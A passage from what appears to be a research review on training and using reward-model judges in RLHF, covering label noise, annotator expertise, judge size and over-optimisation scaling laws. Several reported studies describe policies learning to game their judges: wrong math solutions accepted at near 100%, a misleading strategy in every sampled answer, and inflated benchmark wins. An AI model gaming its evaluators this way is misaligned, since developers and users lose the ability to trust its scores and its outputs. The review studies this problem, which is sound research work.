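as much information as before. Reversing 10% therefore has about the same effect as discarding 36% of the labels. At the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured, that would cost 0.7 points, close to what Wu found. By the same rule, one label from an annotator who is right 80% of the time is worth about 2.3 labels from someone who is right 70% of the time.

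The rule also helps decide whether to label each pair several times. In the summarisation project, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed 77%. If the researchers' verdicts are taken as correct, a majority verdict is worth about 1.5 single labels but requires three. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per pair to cover more pairs.

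People make more mistakes on close pairs, so real labeling errors are not random. Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively, which changed 23% of the 86-million-parameter model's verdicts when the reversed labels were on the clearest pairs and 40% when they were on the closest. The second figure is almost as high as when half of all labels were wrong at random (44%). Reversing every label on the closest pairs is harsher than real annotation, since people should get at least half of them right. But the result shows that a set of labels with a low overall error rate can still be a poor guide to fine distinctions, which are usually the reason for hiring experts.

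Noisy labels do much less harm when the better answer is obvious. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered a judge's average on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. The judge's score on safety, where the better answer is usually clear, stayed above 74% until every label was random.

### More skilled annotators

Less accurate annotators can still be useful if training gives their labels less weight. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability while training the model. On three datasets labelled by crowd workers of varying quality, the method beat the alternatives by up to 7.7 points. On a fourth, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, it made no difference. Removing weak annotators seems less effective, because Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the annotators who agreed least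 with others did not improve their reward model.

The source of the labels can matter more than their number. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. It scored 84.4% on RewardBench with pairs from StackExchange, 77.0% with pairs from Reddit and 69.0% with pairs from Quora. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite a similar result for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench's hardest chat questions, it scored no more than 60% after training on any of three older collections of human labels, but above 80% after training on HelpSteer2. The questions and answers also differ between these collections, so neither result isolates the effect of the annotators' skill.

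*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing judges often outperform non-expert raters, as some translation metrics do, so only the best labels can improve those judges further.

Researchers could use the MultiPref dataset to measure the value of expertise directly, because annotators with different levels of expertise labelled each of its pairs. They could train one judge on the experts' verdicts and an identical one on the other annotators' verdicts about the same pairs, then test both against new experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) has used MultiPref for another purpose, treating a pair as clearer when its four annotators agreed. This raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3 points, or matched the original accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs.

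## Training other models against a small judge

Developers also use judges to train other models. The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, writes answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A small judge that matches a larger one on held-out test pairs may still do this job worse, because the test pairs contained ordinary answers and the policy's answers change during training. Training favours any answer the judge scores highly, including one it overrates, so a kind of answer that the judge overrates can become the policy's usual output even if it was rare in the test pairs.

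*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that gives one of three answers. It gives a good answer (with a quality of 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The judge's score is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, which is 0.2 for the first two answers and 1 for the bad one. The judge therefore scores them 0.62, 0.44 and 0.64. When two of the model's answers differ, the judge scores the better one higher 92% of the time, but the bad answer gets the highest score of the three.

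The simplest way to use such a judge is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score:

| Answers to choose from | Judge's average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

When the judge picks from four answers, it mostly chooses good ones over mediocre ones, but among 100 there is probably a bad one that it scores highest. Raising the judge's score past the point where quality stops improving is called over-optimisation, and it can't be detected from the judge's scores alone.

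A judge's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but training speed also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a judge gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the model being trained is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. In a simplified setting, training with a perfectly accurate judge can be slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The variance also depends on the model being trained, so a judge that works well for training one model may work badly for another.

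Malik and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on their benchmark was a good predictor of how well it worked for best-of-n selection. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good results. They advise developers to copy a leading judge's training recipe and adapt it to the model they are training, rather than download the judge.

### Judge size, labels and over-optimisation

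*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard experiment on over-optimisation. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each small judge and scored the results with the large one. The large judge's scores rose at first and later fell.

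Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. For best-of-n selection it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the large judge's score follows

best-of-n: score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: score = d(α − β ln d)

where α sets the early gain and β the later decline. The researchers had fitted the first formula to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

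With reinforcement learning, a larger judge had a smaller β but almost the same α. Training against a small judge therefore gave similar gains at the start, but the score peaked lower and declined sooner. The policy's size made little difference to how much it over-optimised.

More labels also raised the best score, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, judges of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times did not. The judge of philosophical critiques learned a good deal from a few hundred ratings, so this threshold probably doesn't apply to current models.

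One result favours small judges. Gao and colleagues suspected that two judges with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or through more labels, and found weak evidence for this using best-of-n selection. If it held generally, a small judge that matched a large one on test pairs would be just as good for training other models.

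The researchers distinguish two kinds of error by the judge. Random errors make the real gain smaller than the judge's score suggests, but they do not make quality fall. Quality falls mainly when the judge wrongly scores answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, a judge may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of labels and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best true score reachable by selecting from up to 8,192 answers. This score grew extremely slowly, roughly with √(ln M). At that rate, matching the gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would require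 a total of about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits almost as well and gives a total of 150 million. The pattern persisted when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

Their theory also suggests optimising further as the number of relevant comparisons grows, with the KL divergence increasing as the logarithm of that number. In best-of-n selection, n can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, so someone with ten times as many could choose from about ten times as many answers.

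### Wrong answers that judges accept

School mathematics problems have known answers, so they show directly whether a policy is improving. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies against prompted judges that had to say whether a solution was correct without seeing the answer key. These are the results for the policy with 0.5 billion parameters on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps:

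| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

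Every judge accepted more solutions after training, but the policy did not solve more problems. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Rewards from the answer key produced no clear gain for this policy either, so the judge may not be the reason accuracy stayed level in some cases, though it did cause the collapses in others. For the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge produced a detectable gain.

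Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong solutions by the end of training. Family mattered too, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge held up much worse than the Qwen judge of the same size. How well a judge told right solutions from wrong ones before training partly predicted how well it would hold up, with a correlation of about 0.7 across 12 combinations of judge and policy.

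### Judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores

Wang's judges had no training for the task, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested trained judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Gpt-oss-120b scored, on a scale from 0 to 9, answers to general requests, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

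Some judges learned to give only a score. Others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then had reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for scores closer to gpt-oss-120b's. A third group reasoned too but had only the reinforcement learning. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on held-out answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, and what happened to the policies:

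| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, score only | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, score only, with a marking guide | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | stayed low or fell |
| 4 billion, imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | reached high levels |
| 8 billion, imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | reached high levels |

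A judge's held-out agreement did not predict how well it would work for training other models. The judge with the highest agreement used a marking guide that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request, and it failed when used for training, while a judge less than a third of its size succeeded by this measure. Score-only judges failed at every size, although larger ones failed later and after a higher peak. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy didn't prevent this.

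Judges worked better when they imitated longer reasoning. Policies trained against judges that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning began to over-optimise sooner than those trained against judges that averaged 200, and judges that averaged 982 gave the best results. Reasoning also helped judges that compared two answers. An 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it, and only training against the reasoning judge produced a policy that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Training with comparisons took about six times as long, because the judge had to compare each answer with all the others in its group.

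These results are weaker evidence than they seem that a small reasoning judge can train other models well, because the high scores came partly from outputs that misled the judges. The researchers read 100 answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same misleading strategy in all of them. Changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions to guard against this strategy did not work.

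A judge that had no part in the training also overrated the outputs. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 to compare answers, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. That placed the policy above Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which are far more capable models.

The reasoning judges may have imitated gpt-oss-120b more closely without judging better. They learned from its reasoning, so they probably learned some of its weaknesses, and an output that misled a small judge would then also mislead gpt-oss-120b. The score-only judges had different weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b could detect outputs that exploited them. If experts had replaced gpt-oss-120b, both kinds of failure might have been obvious to anyone who read the answers.

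Reasoning may not even give this advantage reliably. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which reasoning judges did better than answer-only judges on validation tests. The advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers trained policies against the judges.

### Small judges as the source of rewards

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a small trained judge with a large prompted one. The team at Meta gave a language model with 1.4 billion parameters the beginning of a document, had it write several continuations, and trained it towards the ones a judge preferred. The small judge was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, and the large one was gpt-oss-120b.

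| | Original model | Llama judge | gpt-oss-120b judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred over the original's text | 50.0% | 72.1% | 84.3% |
| Coherence | 50.1 | 72.7 | 86.8 |
| Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning | 47.6 | 49.6 | 51.1 |

Training against the small judge produced 64% of the gain in overall quality that training against the larger judge did. The small judge's score on held-out examples had risen from near chance to above 90%, but those examples were easy. Its quality labels came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that deliberately spoiled the original continuations, and no expert took part. Telling a spoiled continuation from the original is a different task from choosing between two reasonable continuations.

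Gpt-oss-120b also evaluated the final quality and coherence, which favours the policy trained with it. The standard tests avoid this problem because they have answer keys, and the small judge produced 57% of the larger one's gain on those tests too. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues describe the small judge as not far behind. They did not try a prompted Llama judge of the same size, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fine-tuning helped.

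Tong and colleagues made that comparison for research ideas. Their judge was the 4-billion-parameter SciJudge, which had learned to predict citations. They used it to train two policies, called Scientific Thinker, with 4 and 30 billion parameters. Each policy reads a recent paper and proposes several follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. SciJudge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins.

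On 200 test papers, evaluators preferred the ideas of the 30-billion-parameter policy, trained with rewards from the citation-trained 4-billion-parameter judge, to those of the original model 81.5% of the time. When the untrained version of the judge supplied the rewards, the figure was 73.0%. On another 200 papers, published after the ones used for training, the figures were 83.0% and 70.5%. Citation training made the judge's rewards more effective, but the untrained judge's rewards were enough to produce about two-thirds of the gain.

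GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro judged the ideas by majority vote. No scientist compared the ideas, and nobody carried them out. The trained policy's ideas also beat GPT-5.2's in 61.0% of comparisons and GLM-5's in 58.5%, but beat Gemini 3 Pro's in only 43.0%. Models judged these comparisons too, including the models whose ideas were competing. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that outputs optimised against one judge could mislead others, so even when three models agree, the policy may have learned from SciJudge to write impressive abstracts rather than to have better ideas.

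Tests with people suggest that the gains can be real but smaller than scores from a model imply. When a small judge of multilingual writing was used to train another model, human raters' grades rose less than half as much as the grades from a larger judge model. Professional writers preferred the paragraphs that the edit-trained judge chose from 20 versions, but choosing from 20 is a much weaker test of a judge than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

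### Fresh feedback during training

The judge goes wrong on answers it has not learned about, so an obvious remedy is to have experts label the policy's new answers and then update the judge. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a new judge, adds βd ln k to the final score. Two rounds add 0.69βd and ten add 2.3βd, so each further round adds less. The 2026 survey of reward hacking also reports diminishing gains from repeated updates.

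In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this on two tasks that resemble the work experts judge. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Each expert wrote a detailed critique and gave a score out of 100. The small judge started as a copy of the model being trained. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert gradings. The researchers measured how much of this gain a small judge could recover with fewer gradings.

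In the first version, expert feedback changes only the judge's instructions. After every 50 training steps, the expert grades 100 new answers. If their average score has fallen by at least a standard deviation, training stops and the expert grades a fresh batch. A strong model uses some of these grades to write 10 or 20 alternative sets of instructions, and the researchers keep the three that make the small judge agree most closely with the expert. Training then resumes.

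In the second version, the researchers fine-tune the judge on the expert's critiques and scores. Every 250 to 800 steps, depending on the task and the budget, the expert grades the policy's latest answers and the researchers update the judge, without waiting for over-optimisation.

| Judge | Task | Gain recovered | Expert gradings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, never updated | stories | 8% | |
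| New instructions | stories | up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, small budget | stories | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, large budget | stories | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Prompted, never updated | research plans | 39% | |
| New instructions | research plans | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned | research plans | 100% | 10 times fewer |

New instructions helped Qwen but not Haiku, which already judged fairly well without them. Even for Qwen, almost all of the benefit came from the first update. Fine-tuning worked much better on both tasks.

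The written critiques were essential. A judge trained only on the expert's scores, with as many gradings as the large budget allowed, was over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. Judges trained on the critiques alone did as well as those trained on both critiques and scores. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, however, training on people's explanations had lowered a judge's accuracy on a fixed test. Explanations may help more when a judge has to withstand optimisation than when it only has to rank existing answers.

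Ye and Benton also retrained the story writer from scratch, using the judges from different rounds. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on answers close to the original policy's. Training against the second- and third-round judges recovered the whole gain, but training against the first-round judge, which had been trained only on the original policy's answers, did not. The later judges had also been trained on more gradings, so their advantage may not come entirely from the newer answers.

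As in the earlier experiments, a model stood in for the expert. Recovering 100% of the gain means earning scores from Claude as high as direct training on those scores would produce, which may not satisfy a novelist or an alignment researcher. The researchers ran each method only once or twice. Even the reduced number of gradings is large for a person. The smallest fine-tuning budget began with 3,000 critiques, which at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours before the first update.
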